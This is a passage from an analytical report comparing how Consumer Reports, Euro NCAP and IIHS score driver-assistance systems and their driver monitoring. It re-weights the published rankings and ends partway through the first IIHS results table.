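The average of the 17 totals rose from 44 in 2020 to 62 in 2023, and every brand that Consumer Reports tested in both rounds scored higher the second time. Mercedes-Benz went from 46 to 72, BMW from 44 to 69 and Toyota from 40 to 65. Some of the higher scores were for new products. Ford's 52 in 2020 was for Co-Pilot 360, which had no camera watching the driver, and its 84 was for BlueCruise. Consumer Reports also limited the later round to cars that could combine adaptive cruise control with lane centering at highway speeds, which excluded departure-only systems like those from Buick and Mazda that had finished last in 2020.

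Tesla's product had changed less than most. Fisher said that Autopilot had gained features but kept its basic functions, and that it still lacked shared steering and effective driver monitoring. Its category marks did not improve either:

| Tesla Autopilot | 2020 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and performance | 9 | 9 |
| Keeping driver engaged | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 7 | 5 |
| Clear when safe to use | 2 | 3 |
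| Unresponsive driver | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 61 |

Tesla's total rose by four points between the rounds, although two of its marks fell by two and only one rose, by one. Consumer Reports most likely changed the weights as well as the tests. Applying the estimated 2022–23 weights to Tesla's 2020 marks gives a total of about 64, and rounding can't account for the difference from the published 57. The same weights give Cadillac at least 72 for 2020, instead of the published 69. If the later weights had applied in both rounds, Tesla's total would have fallen by about three points.

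Even within the later round, the five systems added in October may have faced a different course from the first 12, whose totals Consumer Reports carried over. *A Tour of CR's New $1 Million ADAS Auto Test Loop* describes a 1.5-mile track loop that Consumer Reports built for driving assistance systems, with features such as split lanes, merges and exit ramps. *Consumer Reports built a $1 million road to test semi-automated driving features* (Gastelu, 2023) reported on the loop in May 2023, between the two test periods.

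Buyers can therefore infer almost nothing about how much a system improved from its change in points between 2020 and 2023. The change in Tesla's rank is more informative. Six of the seven brands above it in October 2023 had ranked below it in 2020, so newcomers alone don't explain its fall. But Tesla fell relative to other systems on a revised set of tests, which is not evidence that driving with Autopilot had become more dangerous.

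### The ranking without capability and ease of use

For readers who care mainly about safeguards, the table below leaves out the two categories least related to them. It weights the other three (engagement, clarity and unresponsive driver) in the estimated ratio of 20 to 12.5 to 12.5, and rescales the total so that full marks in all three give 100.

| System | Safeguards only | New rank | Published rank |
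|---|---|---|---|
| Ford/Lincoln BlueCruise | 82 | 1 | 1 |
| General Motors Super Cruise | 77 | 2 | 2 |
| BMW | 49 | 3 | 4 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 47 | 4= | 3 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 47 | 4= | 6 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 47 | 4= | 13= |
| Volkswagen/Audi | 44 | 7= | 7 |
| Jaguar/Land Rover | 44 | 7= | 15= |
| Lucid | 43 | 9 | 9= |
| Rivian | 41 | 10 | 9= |
| Volvo/Polestar | 40 | 11 | 15= |
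| Subaru | 39 | 12 | 9= |
| Toyota/Lexus | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| Hyundai Highway Driving Assist 2 | 33 | 14 | 9= |
| Tesla Autopilot | 33 | 15 | 8 |
| Honda/Acura | 32 | 16= | 13= |
| Hyundai Highway Driving Assist | 32 | 16= | 17 |

Ford and General Motors remain the top two, and General Motors' lead over third place grows from three points to 28. The estimated weights hardly affect which two systems lead, because Super Cruise has a higher mark than every system except Ford's in all three categories, and BlueCruise has the highest marks in two of them and shares the next-highest in the third. Their order is less certain, since Super Cruise would rank first if the unresponsive-driver category counted for more than the other two combined.

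The top two systems both have a camera that the driver cannot switch off or cover while using the system. Several rivals also have cameras but make them optional. Nissan put one in the Ariya with ProPILOT Assist 2.0 but let drivers turn it off in a menu, and a spokesperson told Consumer Reports that Nissan had no plans to remove that choice. The new system's published scores in the three safeguard categories were 5, 3 and 6, the same as those of Nissan's old system, which has no camera. The leaders' position therefore depends little on the weights, but it does depend on whether compulsory cameras keep real drivers attentive, which Consumer Reports did not measure.

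The middle of the ranking is much less stable. Toyota drops from fifth to thirteenth, and the older Nissan system rises from joint thirteenth to joint fourth. Both changes also occur if engagement gets 25% and the other two safeguard categories 10% each. Nissan's older system beat Toyota's by one mark in each of the three safeguard categories but finished seven points behind in Consumer Reports' totals because Toyota's was better at steering and speed control. A buyer who read those totals as a safety ranking would have chosen mainly on those two abilities.

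The new order in the middle is no more reliable than the old one. Fifteen systems now score between 32 and 49, and rounding could move any of them by up to five points, so the difference between BMW and Mercedes-Benz is meaningless. The new ranking also does not show which systems are safest. Drivers have to intervene more often when a system drifts out of its lane, however well it monitors them, and Jaguar/Land Rover rose to joint seventh even though its car was the worst of all at staying in its lane on city streets.

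### A driver who does not respond

BlueCruise's lowest marks were for ease of use and for handling an unresponsive driver, both 6. Its total of 84 makes the second easy to miss. BlueCruise is quicker than most systems to warn a driver who looks away. But if the driver has fainted and never responds, the car slows to 6 mph and keeps driving in the same lane indefinitely, without putting on its hazard lights or calling for help. Motorway traffic doing 70 mph would approach it at 64 mph.

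Super Cruise and Mercedes-Benz's system stop the car, switch on the hazard lights and call for help, which Consumer Reports considered the smarter response. They stop in the car's current lane, which is hardly safe either, but the lights warn other drivers and the call alerts someone to send an ambulance.

Mercedes-Benz also scored 6 in this category, for nearly opposite reasons. Its car is slow to give the first audible alert but handles the end of the emergency well. Even from the category score, then, a buyer can't tell whether a car warns early but never stops or warns late but does stop.

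Under the estimated weights, this category could have had little effect on the result. If BlueCruise had scored 1 instead of 6, its total would have been about 78, still ahead of Super Cruise. Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist 2 did score 1. Once it classifies the driver as unresponsive, it stops steering and holds the car at 40 mph. Consumer Reports found this worse in some ways than the original system, but the new version's total was 12 points higher, mainly because it steered better the rest of the time. Subaru's system also stops steering and does not slow the car.

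A small weight is defensible if drivers rarely become incapacitated, since a feature needed once in many millions of miles should perhaps count for less than one used every day. But a buyer with a heart condition might reasonably choose a much larger weight, which would change the order of the top three.

### Driver monitoring in the overall car score

Most car buyers see Consumer Reports' Overall Score, which combines a car's road tests, reliability, owner satisfaction and safety, but never see the assistance ranking. In 2020 the assistance tests did not affect the Overall Score. In January 2022, Consumer Reports' *Driver Monitoring Systems by Ford and GM Are Only Ones to Earn* announced a two-point bonus for cars whose active driving assistance came with adequate driver monitoring. Cars with the assistance but without adequate monitoring would lose two points from model year 2024 and four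 from model year 2026.

"Adequate" means the system reliably detects inattention, alerts the driver while the automation is on, and escalates its warnings if the driver does not react. Ideally it then stops the car. Funkhouser added that drivers should not be able to engage the assistance if the camera can't see them, and that a hand on the wheel should not be enough. Consumer Reports also reserved the right to withhold the points over privacy, for example if a carmaker used cabin video for something other than safety. Only BlueCruise and Super Cruise qualified in 2022, and they were still the only two in October 2023. BlueCruise qualified even though it does not stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

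The rule is a threshold and uses nothing else from the assistance ranking. Mercedes-Benz's system, which scored 72, and the older Hyundai system, which scored 47, both failed to earn the bonus. A car without lane centering loses no points, which fits Funkhouser's view that carmakers should either provide adequate safeguards or not offer the combination.

Two to four points can matter between close rivals. In the 2025 brand rankings, Subaru averaged 79 and BMW 78, according to Autobody News' *Subaru Surpasses BMW in 2025 Consumer Reports Rankings*. But good marks elsewhere can easily make up for the lost points. Fisher told AARP that Consumer Reports had deducted points because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, but Tesla's Model Y was still a Top Pick for 2024. It beat Hyundai's Ioniq 6, which had better test scores, because Tesla drivers could find chargers more easily.

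Consumer Reports still deducts points from cars that have active driving assistance without effective driver monitoring. *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars*, its current account of the rules, describes this deduction but does not give the number of points. It lists extra credit for AEB, blind spot warning and rear cross traffic warning, which it describes as proven to reduce crashes, injuries and deaths, but no longer mentions a bonus for driver monitoring.

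### Consumer Reports' position in late 2026

The October 2023 list appears to be Consumer Reports' latest ranking of these systems. It was still the current one on the organisation's website in September 2026, so buyers comparing new cars see results from tests that are three to four years old. Consumer Reports said in 2023 that it would evaluate the Polestar 3 once it arrived with a driver-facing camera, but the list still has a single entry for Volvo and Polestar, with a score of 53.

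The gap is widest for Tesla, whose score of 61 is for Autopilot. The ranking does not score Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the more ambitious system that Tesla sells for city streets as well as highways. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) pointed out that this system is still Level 2 despite its name. In a road test of an earlier Model Y, Consumer Reports said it would avoid the option because the car could change lanes on its own or turn abruptly and unexpectedly. CBS News reported in 2026 that Consumer Reports still recommended against using it.

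Consumer Reports still recommends the car despite that advice. The Model Y is again the electric vehicle choice in its *Best Cars of the Year*, the Top Picks for 2026, and one tester in its *Tesla Model Y Road Test* called the 2026 car's driver assistance capabilities impressive. Consumer Reports also calls Ford's BlueCruise "excellent" in the F-150 entry of the same Top Picks list, published after two fatal crashes involving the system. In October 2026, the organisation again cautioned drivers about relying too much on what their cars can do (Broderick, 2026, *Consumer Reports warns drivers not to overrely on new car technology*).

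Consumer Reports' new Safety Verdict rates a whole car's safety on braking, handling, IIHS crash tests, ease of use and standard equipment such as AEB (Consumer Reports, *Car Safety Guide*, 2026). The criteria include neither lane centering nor driver monitoring, so active driving assistance does not count toward the rating. The resulting brand ranking differs greatly from the assistance ranking. In *Safest Car Brands Ranked by Consumer Reports' Safety Verdict* (Barry, 2026), Mazda, which had the worst assistance score in 2020, came first of 29 brands. Cadillac was 18th, Ford 20th and Tesla 26th. Lincoln, which shares BlueCruise and its score of 84 with Ford, was fourth.

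## Euro NCAP's assisted driving grades

In Consumer Reports' weighted total, good steering and speed control can offset weak safeguards. Euro NCAP scores many of the same features, but it gives a car no credit for assistance that exceeds the car's ability to keep the driver engaged.

Euro NCAP first published results for these systems in 2018 and has graded them since 2020. It developed the tests with Thatcham Research, a British research centre funded by insurers. In 2024 Euro NCAP tightened its requirements for driver monitoring and added motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians to the tests. The current rules came into force in January 2026 and cover interurban roads as well as motorways.

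### The balance rule

Each car gets three marks out of 100. Vehicle assistance ($V$) is how well the car controls its speed and steering. Driver engagement ($E$) is how well the car and its maker keep the driver informed and involved. Safety backup ($B$) is what the car does when something goes wrong. The lower of the first two marks becomes the "assistance competence" score, and Euro NCAP adds safety backup to it:

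$$\text{total} = \min(V, E) + B$$

A system needs at least 160 points out of 200 for a Very Good grade, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry. The grading rule and thresholds are the same in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020) and *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026).

A car with 90 for assistance and 50 for engagement therefore scores 50, the same as a car with 50 for both. The first car's maker can raise its score only by improving engagement. Euro NCAP, like Consumer Reports, reasons that a more capable car must do more to keep the driver involved. If so, the first car might be more dangerous than the second, but the rule only withholds credit for the extra assistance and doesn't deduct points for it.

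The points for each element have also changed little:

| Part | Element | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | Speed limits | 25 | 25 |
| | Adaptive cruise control | 40 | 45 |
| | Steering | 35 | 30 |
| Driver engagement | Name, advertising and instructions | 25 | 25 |
| | Display of what is switched on | 25 | 25 |
| | Driver monitoring | 25 | 25 |
| | Sharing the steering | 25 | 25 |
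| Safety backup | Blocked sensors | 25 | 25 |
| | Sleeping or unresponsive driver | 25 | 25 |
| | Collision avoidance | 50 | 50 |

The requirements for earning those points have changed much more, so a Good from 2020 does not mean the same thing as a Good under the current rules.

### Vehicle assistance

On the track, testers drive towards a dummy car that is stationary, moving slowly or braking. In the 2020 version, the approach speeds for a stationary car ran from 70 to 130 km/h. In another test, a dummy car cuts in from the next lane. In the cut-out test, the car ahead swerves away three seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, and the test car must then respond to that vehicle. Only braking by adaptive cruise control counts in these tests, which Euro NCAP defined in 2020 as braking of up to about 5 m/s², roughly half that of a full emergency stop.

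In the steering test, the car drives through an S-bend at 80, 100 and 120 km/h without help from the driver. It should always steer in the right direction, but Euro NCAP doesn't expect it to stay in the middle of the lane throughout. The remaining points cover features such as adjusting to a new speed limit and helping with lane changes.

The current protocol also has tests with motorcycles, a pedestrian and a cyclist. Slowing for bends, roundabouts, junctions, traffic lights and stop signs is worth only 3 points altogether, so a car could do badly on all of them and still get a high mark. No points depend on whether the car stops drivers from using the system on unsuitable roads.

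### Driver engagement

A quarter of the engagement mark concerns what buyers learn before they use the system, including up to 10 points for its name. A name containing "assist" or a variant gets all 10, a neutral name gets 5, and one that implies too much automation, for example with "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive", gets none. By this rule, Renault's Active Driver Assist should get 10 points, Porsche's InnoDrive with Active Lane-Keeping 5 and Tesla's Autopilot none. The rule is unclear about names that contain both kinds of word, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist.

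Accurate advertising is worth 5 points, and a car loses all 5 for a single violation. Testers check brochures, television advertisements and the carmaker's website for claims or pictures that exaggerate the system, such as a picture of a driver with no hands on the wheel. A quick start guide and a clear handbook are worth 5 points each.

A carmaker can win these points by renaming its system, without changing how the car drives. Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after regulatory pressure over the old name, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026). Under Euro NCAP's rule, that would raise the name mark from 0 to 10. A name could well affect how much drivers trust a system, but the protocol doesn't measure that trust.

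The display points go mainly to cars that show, in the driver's line of sight, which functions are on. When the car reduces its assistance, it should also make a sound or vibrate, which should make standby easier to notice.

Driver monitoring has changed most. In 2020, a car earned 10 of the 25 points for meeting the legal minimum, which allowed it to wait 30 seconds after the driver let go of the wheel before sounding a warning. The other 15 were for direct monitoring, which Euro NCAP had no standard way to test yet. Now a car earns 20 of the 25 points for detecting a driver who is looking away for a long time, glancing away repeatedly or using a phone. The other 5 are for detecting hands on the wheel, and a sensor that only measures steering force no longer counts. A car can make up lost monitoring points by locking the driver out of the system for the rest of the journey after about three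 distractions within half an hour.

Euro NCAP allows a car to warn a distracted driver later when the assistance system is on. For example, a car that normally warns a driver after 3 seconds of looking away may wait 4.5 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 50 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. In at least some critical situations, such as complex traffic, the warning must still come as early as it does in manual driving.

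The last 25 points are for shared steering. A tester turns the wheel as if to avoid a pothole, and instruments compare the force needed with lane centering on and off. If lane centering increases the force by no more than a third, the car gets 5 points. In 2020, a system that kept assisting throughout earned the other 20, one that stopped and then resumed by itself earned 10, and one that the driver had to switch back on earned none. The current protocol no longer has the 10-point score, and it also requires the system to resume by itself after a lane change.

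A 2020 car that measured only steering force and paused its steering whenever the driver took over could lose 20 engagement points under today's rules, even though the car itself had not changed.

### Safety backup

Half of this mark is for avoiding collisions. Testers repeat the adaptive cruise control scenarios, but this time AEB counts too, and some of the tests are harder. In the cut-out test, for instance, the car ahead swerves two seconds before impact instead of three.

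In each test with another vehicle, a car earns a full mark for avoiding the collision and half a mark for slowing enough before impact. A car that does neither can still earn a quarter of a mark for warning the driver at least 1.5 seconds before impact. In 2020, a car had to slow by more than 5 km/h to earn the half mark, so one that hit a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h instead of 130 earned it. A car now has to slow by more than 30 km/h.

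Capability still has some effect on this part of the grade, despite the balance rule. A car whose lane centering gets through the S-bend also automatically earns up to 20 backup points, which it keeps even if its engagement mark is poor. However, cars can earn the same points with emergency lane keeping, so the points do not reward only good lane centering.

To test how a system responds to blocked sensors, testers cover each camera and radar with material that stops its signal, both before the car starts and while it is moving. If the system remains available, the car gets no points unless the maker has declared that the system works without that sensor and a test confirms this. Snow on a parked car can block a radar in the same way.

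If the driver stops responding, a car earns 10 points for keeping control of the steering and slowing to a stop or a crawl. It can earn up to 5 more for moving to a slower lane or the emergency lane. A car that crawls indefinitely, as Ford's BlueCruise did in Consumer Reports' test, could therefore earn the same 10 points as one that stops.

Euro NCAP's tests are probably fairly repeatable, because most of them specify speeds, distances and forces. But carmakers are more involved than they are in Consumer Reports' tests, which use anonymously bought cars. They supply predictions of collision performance and a file on how their driver monitoring works, and the laboratory checks only a sample of the monitoring claims. Carmakers can also have the test track registered as a motorway in the test car, so that systems restricted to mapped roads work there.

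### Tesla's Moderate grades

Tough, Grover and Avery list the results of the first 21 cars, tested from 2020 to 2022, in *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology*. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 scored 135, which earned it a Moderate grade and ranked it sixth among the first ten cars. Teslarati found the result peculiar because the car had top scores in part of the test. If Euro NCAP had averaged the car's assistance and engagement marks instead of taking the lower one, its total would have risen by half the gap between them. A gap of 10 points would have been enough for a Good grade, and a gap of 50 for Very Good.

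The Tesla Model S got the same grade five years later. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives it 30 for assistance competence and 94 for safety backup. The announcement doesn't give the vehicle assistance mark separately, but the criticisms are mostly about engagement, so the 30 is almost certainly the engagement mark. Suppose vehicle assistance was 80:

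- Under the balance rule, the total is 30 + 94 = 124, which is Moderate.
- With an average of assistance and engagement, it is 55 + 94 = 149, which is Good.

The assumed assistance mark of 80 matters little to this comparison, since any mark from 62 to 100 would have given Good. A simple average of all three parts comes to 68%, which is still Moderate. The car would have needed an assistance mark of 86 to reach 70% and a Good.

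Euro NCAP objected to the name Autopilot and to advertising that suggested full automation. It also found that the steering resisted the driver and that the system switched off when the driver overrode it. Under the point values shared by the 2020 and 2026 protocols, Tesla would have lost 10 points for the name, 5 for the advertising and 20 for the system switching off. These add up to half of the 70 engagement points the car lost.

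The Model S would have scored 134 with a better name, and 139 with accurate advertising as well, one point short of Good. If Tesla had kept the name but made the system stay on while the driver steered, the car would have scored 144. The low grade therefore depended more on the car's behavior than on the system's name, although the name got more attention.

Even so, a car that scored 30 for assistance competence got a Moderate grade. The balance rule stops capability from making up for weak engagement, but safety backup still can. A car with full marks for backup could get an Entry grade without any engagement points.

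### Results from 2024 to 2026

Euro NCAP graded five cars in October 2024 (Euro NCAP, 2024). The BMW i5 and Mercedes-Benz C-Class were Very Good, and the Volkswagen ID.7 and Volvo EC40 were Good. The Chinese electric BYD ATTO 3 was the first car labelled "Not Recommended". Its adaptive cruise control performed poorly against stationary vehicles. If the driver stopped responding, the system eventually stopped steering but kept controlling the speed. The car also scored zero for driver monitoring, according to Reuters' *Euro NCAP snubs BYD's Atto 3 driver assistance system* (2024).

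Some of the less expensive cars among the nine that Euro NCAP graded in June 2025 earned high grades. The Renault 5 and Kia EV3 were graded Very Good, as were the Toyota bZ4X and Porsche Macan. The Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 were Good, and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS were Moderate. The Volvo's driver had to look away from the road to read alerts on the central touchscreen, and the car did not lock the driver out of the assistance system after repeated hands-off warnings.

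BYD responded to its grade by changing the system. It sent owners of the 2022 model a software update and put a new system in the 2025 model, and Euro NCAP (2025) assessed both:

| Car | Assistance competence | Safety backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85 | 92 | 177 | Very Good |
| BYD ATTO 3, 2025 model | 67 | 80 | 147 | Good |
| BYD ATTO 3, 2022 model after update | 60 | 72 | 132 | Moderate |
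| Tesla Model S | 30 | 94 | 124 | Moderate |
| BYD ATTO 3, 2022 model before update | 55 | 35 | 90 | Not Recommended |

The update more than doubled the older car's safety backup score. Owners who haven't installed it still have the system Euro NCAP warned against.

The original ATTO 3 scored much higher than the Model S for assistance competence. The Model S got a better grade only because of its safety backup score. For a buyer who worries mostly about drivers losing attention, the two scores are more useful than the grade.

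Euro NCAP does not appear to have published any assisted driving grades under the 2026 protocol yet. The first cars rated under its new star system, the BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT, both got five stars in July, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026).

Euro NCAP's assisted driving grades and star ratings used to be independent. In 2025, the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y were best in class in the star ratings, while the Model S was graded Moderate for assisted driving. Under the 2026 rules, a car with an assisted driving system gets no driver monitoring points in its star rating unless it earns at least half of the points for driver monitoring and at least half of those for shared steering. A car that switches off its lane centering whenever the driver steers would fail this requirement, because it can earn at most 5 of the 25 points for shared steering. The assisted driving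 grade itself still has no such minimum for driver engagement.

### The case for the criteria

Tough and colleagues, who worked on the scheme at Thatcham, argue that driving assistance should prevent common types of crash. Keeping a safe speed and distance should stop a car from running into the one ahead, and lane guidance should stop it from drifting off the road. They also expect drivers to be less tired on long journeys. These are plausible reasons to score speed control and steering, but they did not measure these benefits in their paper.

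For driver engagement, they cite a 2018 study by Tivesten, Victor and colleagues subtitled "Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel", and conclude from it that a driver must unmistakably understand that the system only assists. This supports scoring names, instructions and shared steering, all of which could affect what drivers expect of the car. It gives less support for scoring driver monitoring, because a driver looking at the hazard with both hands on the wheel would satisfy any of the monitors that Euro NCAP tests.

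Richard Schram, Euro NCAP's technical director, said that drivers will not use badly designed or unpredictable systems, so any safety benefit is lost. Euro NCAP added road tests in 2026 partly for this reason. Matthew Avery, who co-wrote the paper and is now at Euro NCAP, made a similar complaint about annoying technology to McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*. Like Consumer Reports' credit for pleasant systems, this argument depends on the assumption that using the systems makes driving safer. The designers of the grades expected basic systems to bring a benefit, so they created the Entry grade to avoid discouraging them.

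Tough and colleagues cite the spread of results, from 101 for the Peugeot 2008 to 185 for the Mercedes EQE, as evidence that the scheme works. The spread shows that the tests can tell systems apart, but not that the differences matter for safety, since scores for seat comfort would also vary between cars. The grades may not be fully consistent either. The paper lists both the Volkswagen Passat and the Hyundai Ioniq 5 at 137 but grades the Passat Good and the Hyundai Moderate, although both should be Moderate under the thresholds.

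The paper also reports that most of the 21 systems were balanced and only one appeared imbalanced. If so, the balance rule made little difference to the other 20 cars, whose grades mainly reflected vehicle assistance and safety backup. Nissan's improvement is consistent with this. Its Juke scored 134 in 2020 and its Qashqai scored 167 in 2022. The paper attributes the higher score to better technical capability, such as slowing for junctions and roundabouts, while engagement stayed high.

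They did find that carmakers responded to the scheme. Besides Nissan, they mention a maker that improved its steering with a software update and raised its grade from Moderate to Good. This is good evidence that the grades influence carmakers, but a car can score better on the tests without becoming safer on the road.

Neither the paper nor Euro NCAP's announcements compare the grades with crash data. Such a comparison would be difficult because Euro NCAP tests each car with all its assisted driving options, which many cars on the road will not have. AEB also contributes to the safety backup mark, so if cars with higher grades crashed less, researchers would still have to work out whether assisted driving or better emergency braking was the reason.

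## The IIHS ratings of safeguards against misuse

IIHS rates only the safeguards that are supposed to keep drivers watching the road and stop them from misusing the system. It gives no credit for how well the car drives, whereas Euro NCAP gives credit for this up to a limit.

### Why IIHS leaves driving ability out

When IIHS (2022) announced the programme, it said the ratings would not cover other features that could contribute to crashes, such as how well cameras and radar identify obstacles. One reason was insurance data. IIHS president David Harkey said claims had shown no reduction from partial automation, whereas AEB cut rear-end collisions by half, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*. Jessica Jermakian, who runs vehicle research at IIHS, said the same of lane centering and adaptive cruise control in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us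 Which Driver Aids Actually Work*: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." If that is right, there is little safety reason to reward smoother steering and more reason to limit the harm an inattentive driver can do. Harkey also said the United States had no federal rules for such safeguards, so IIHS wrote its own.

Even if automation drove every interstate mile in the US without crashing, crash deaths would fall by at most 17% and injuries by 9%, according to a 2016 IIHS estimate. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the development of the ratings, cites this estimate in *Advanced driver assistance*. The limit would be higher for systems that also work on city streets.

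But the IIHS ratings don't take into account how often a system makes driving mistakes, and such a mistake contributed to one of the crashes that IIHS cited in 2022. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot accelerated into a highway crash barrier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the driver was most likely distracted by a game on his phone. Better safeguards might have made him look up, but a system that didn't drive at the barrier would also have prevented the crash.

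IIHS rates features meant to reduce the share of dangerous mistakes that the driver fails to correct, which is $d$ in the formula for crashes per engaged mile. It also checks that AEB is switched on, which affects $b$. It does not rate the number of mistakes ($m$), whether the system works on unsuitable roads, or whether its name or advertising misleads people.

### Testing whether the car notices

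Most of the driver monitoring tests start the same way. The driver takes the car to the speed limit, or to 45 mph on a test track, switches the system on and drives properly for at least five seconds. Then the driver does one of the following:

| What the driver does | What the system must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Tries to switch the system on with black foil over the camera | Refuse, or give an alert within 5 seconds |
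| Covers the camera while the system is on | Give an alert within 10 seconds |
| Tries to switch the system on with their face covered | Refuse, or give an alert within 5 seconds |
| Covers their face while the system is on | Give an alert within 10 seconds |
| Looks down at the steering wheel with their head up | Give an alert within 15 seconds |
| Looks down with their head lowered | Give an alert within 15 seconds |
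| Takes both hands off the wheel to hold a phone-sized foam block | Give an alert within 15 seconds |
| Does the same with a weight strapped to the wheel | Give an alert within 15 seconds |

The driver covers their face by draping thin cheesecloth over a baseball cap, and can still see the road through it. The weight is an adjustable ankle weight of up to 5 lb, which can fool a sensor that only measures force on the wheel. Hands-free systems must also pass the foam block tests, because IIHS wants the driver's hands ready to grab the wheel even when they don't have to be on it.

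A system gets a good rating if it monitors the driver's eyes, head and hands, an acceptable rating if it monitors two of these, and a marginal rating if it monitors one. It gets credit for monitoring the eyes or head only if it also passes both camera-covering tests and at least one face-covering test. The BMW system has a camera but did not react when testers covered the lens or the driver's face, so only its hand detection counted. BMW's system got the same marginal rating as the Mercedes-Benz system, which has no camera.

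This rule probably also explains why General Motors' Super Cruise was rated poor for driver monitoring. It was rated good for attention reminders, so it must be able to detect when a driver is looking down with both hands off the wheel. Since it is a hands-free system, it presumably does so by tracking the driver's head or eyes. It most likely earned no credit for monitoring because it did not react in time when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. The poor rating does not mean that the camera can't detect where the driver is looking.

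IIHS uses the worst result from three trials, and for most tests the driver gets out, locks the car and restarts it between trials. Using the worst result is strict, because a system that passes 90% of the time has a 27% chance of failing at least one of the three. Another team could well get a different result for a system that is only fairly reliable.

### Reminders and emergency procedures

One longer test covers both categories. For up to 35 seconds, the driver looks down at the steering wheel, holds the foam block in both hands and ignores everything the car does, while a second person in the passenger seat watches the road. The rating for attention reminders depends on how soon the car uses two kinds of alert at once, such as a chime and a message on the instrument panel, and how soon it escalates. It can escalate by adding a third kind, such as pulsing the brakes or tugging the seat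 belt, or by starting to slow down.

| Rating | Two kinds of alert | Third kind of alert, or slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Within 10 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
| Acceptable | Within 15 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
| Marginal | Within 15 seconds | Later or never |
| Poor | Later or never | Does not matter |

Lexus's Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and started to slow after 16. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link gave its first two alerts after about six seconds but pulsed the brakes only after about 21 seconds, so it missed a good rating by roughly a second. Seven systems failed to give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Even a good rating allows a long lapse, since a car doing 70 mph covers about 310 metres in ten seconds.

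IIHS rates emergency procedures on three requirements. The car must start slowing within 35 seconds, either to a stop or to no more than 10 mph, and it must call for help. It must also lock the driver out of the system until they restart the car, but only after they have taken back control, so that the car isn't left with nobody steering. A system that meets all three requirements is rated good, while meeting two is rated acceptable, one marginal and none poor.

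IIHS relies on manufacturers for some of this information. For every car, it asks the manufacturer whether the system calls for help and locks the driver out. For systems that work only on certain mapped roads, it also needs the manufacturer to verify the reminder test, the tests of resuming after a stop and the two seat belt tests. Super Cruise's good ratings for reminders, emergency procedures and safety features therefore rest partly on information from General Motors.

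### Lane changes, stops, steering and other safety features

IIHS relies on the owner's manual or the manufacturer's statement to determine whether the car can change lanes without the driver's involvement. If it can, it gets a poor rating. The driver counts as involved if they start or confirm the lane change by using the turn signal, pressing a button or glancing over their shoulder. Only Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving could change lanes without any of these actions.

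Two tests check whether the system resumes driving automatically after a stop. In both, a lead car brakes to a halt and later pulls away. The lead car waits two minutes in one test, and in the other it waits at least ten seconds while the driver of the test car looks down. The test car fails if it moves off automatically. It is rated acceptable if it fails only the two-minute test, and marginal if it fails only the test with the driver looking down.

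To test shared steering, the driver moves the car to within 30 cm of a lane line, holds it there for five seconds and lets go of the wheel. Lane centering that stays on throughout earns a good rating. If it pauses but resumes within three seconds, the rating is acceptable when the car clearly signals the change to the driver and marginal when it doesn't. Super Cruise can resume by itself but was still rated poor, presumably because it took longer than three seconds.

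The last category, safety features, has six tests. The system should:

- refuse to switch on if the driver is not wearing a seat belt;
- start its attention alerts if the driver unbuckles on the move;
- refuse to switch on while AEB is off, or turn AEB back on;
- do the same for lane departure warning and prevention;
- stop the driver from switching off AEB while it is running;
- stop the driver from switching off lane departure warning and prevention while it is running.

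A system is rated good if it meets all six requirements, acceptable if it meets five, marginal if it meets four and poor if it meets fewer. Switching off without an alert isn't enough. Volvo's Pilot Assist did this when the driver unbuckled, which could leave the driver unaware that the car had stopped steering. The two Genesis systems failed every requirement in this category.

### How the categories combine

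A good rating in a category costs nothing. Each lower rating carries penalty points, which IIHS calls demerits:

| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Shared steering | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Resuming after a stop | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – |

A total of 0 to 9 makes the overall rating good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal and 50 or more poor.

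Lexus's Teammate, for example, was rated marginal for driver monitoring (15), acceptable for emergency procedures (5) and acceptable for resuming after a stop (1). It was rated good in the other four categories, so its total is 21 and its overall rating is acceptable.

A system automatically gets a poor overall rating if it doesn't monitor the driver at all or gives no alerts when the driver disengages. A poor rating for safety features has the same result, because it adds 50 points by itself. A poor rating for monitoring, reminders or emergency procedures limits the overall rating to marginal. A system rated poor for lane changes, resuming and shared steering would have only 20 points and could still be rated acceptable overall.

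### The first results

IIHS tested 14 systems from nine carmakers and published the results in March 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table shows the IIHS category ratings by their initials, along with the total demerits.

| System | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Lane change | Resuming | Steering | Safety features | Demerits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
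| Lexus Teammate | M | G | A | G | A | G | G | 21 | Acceptable |
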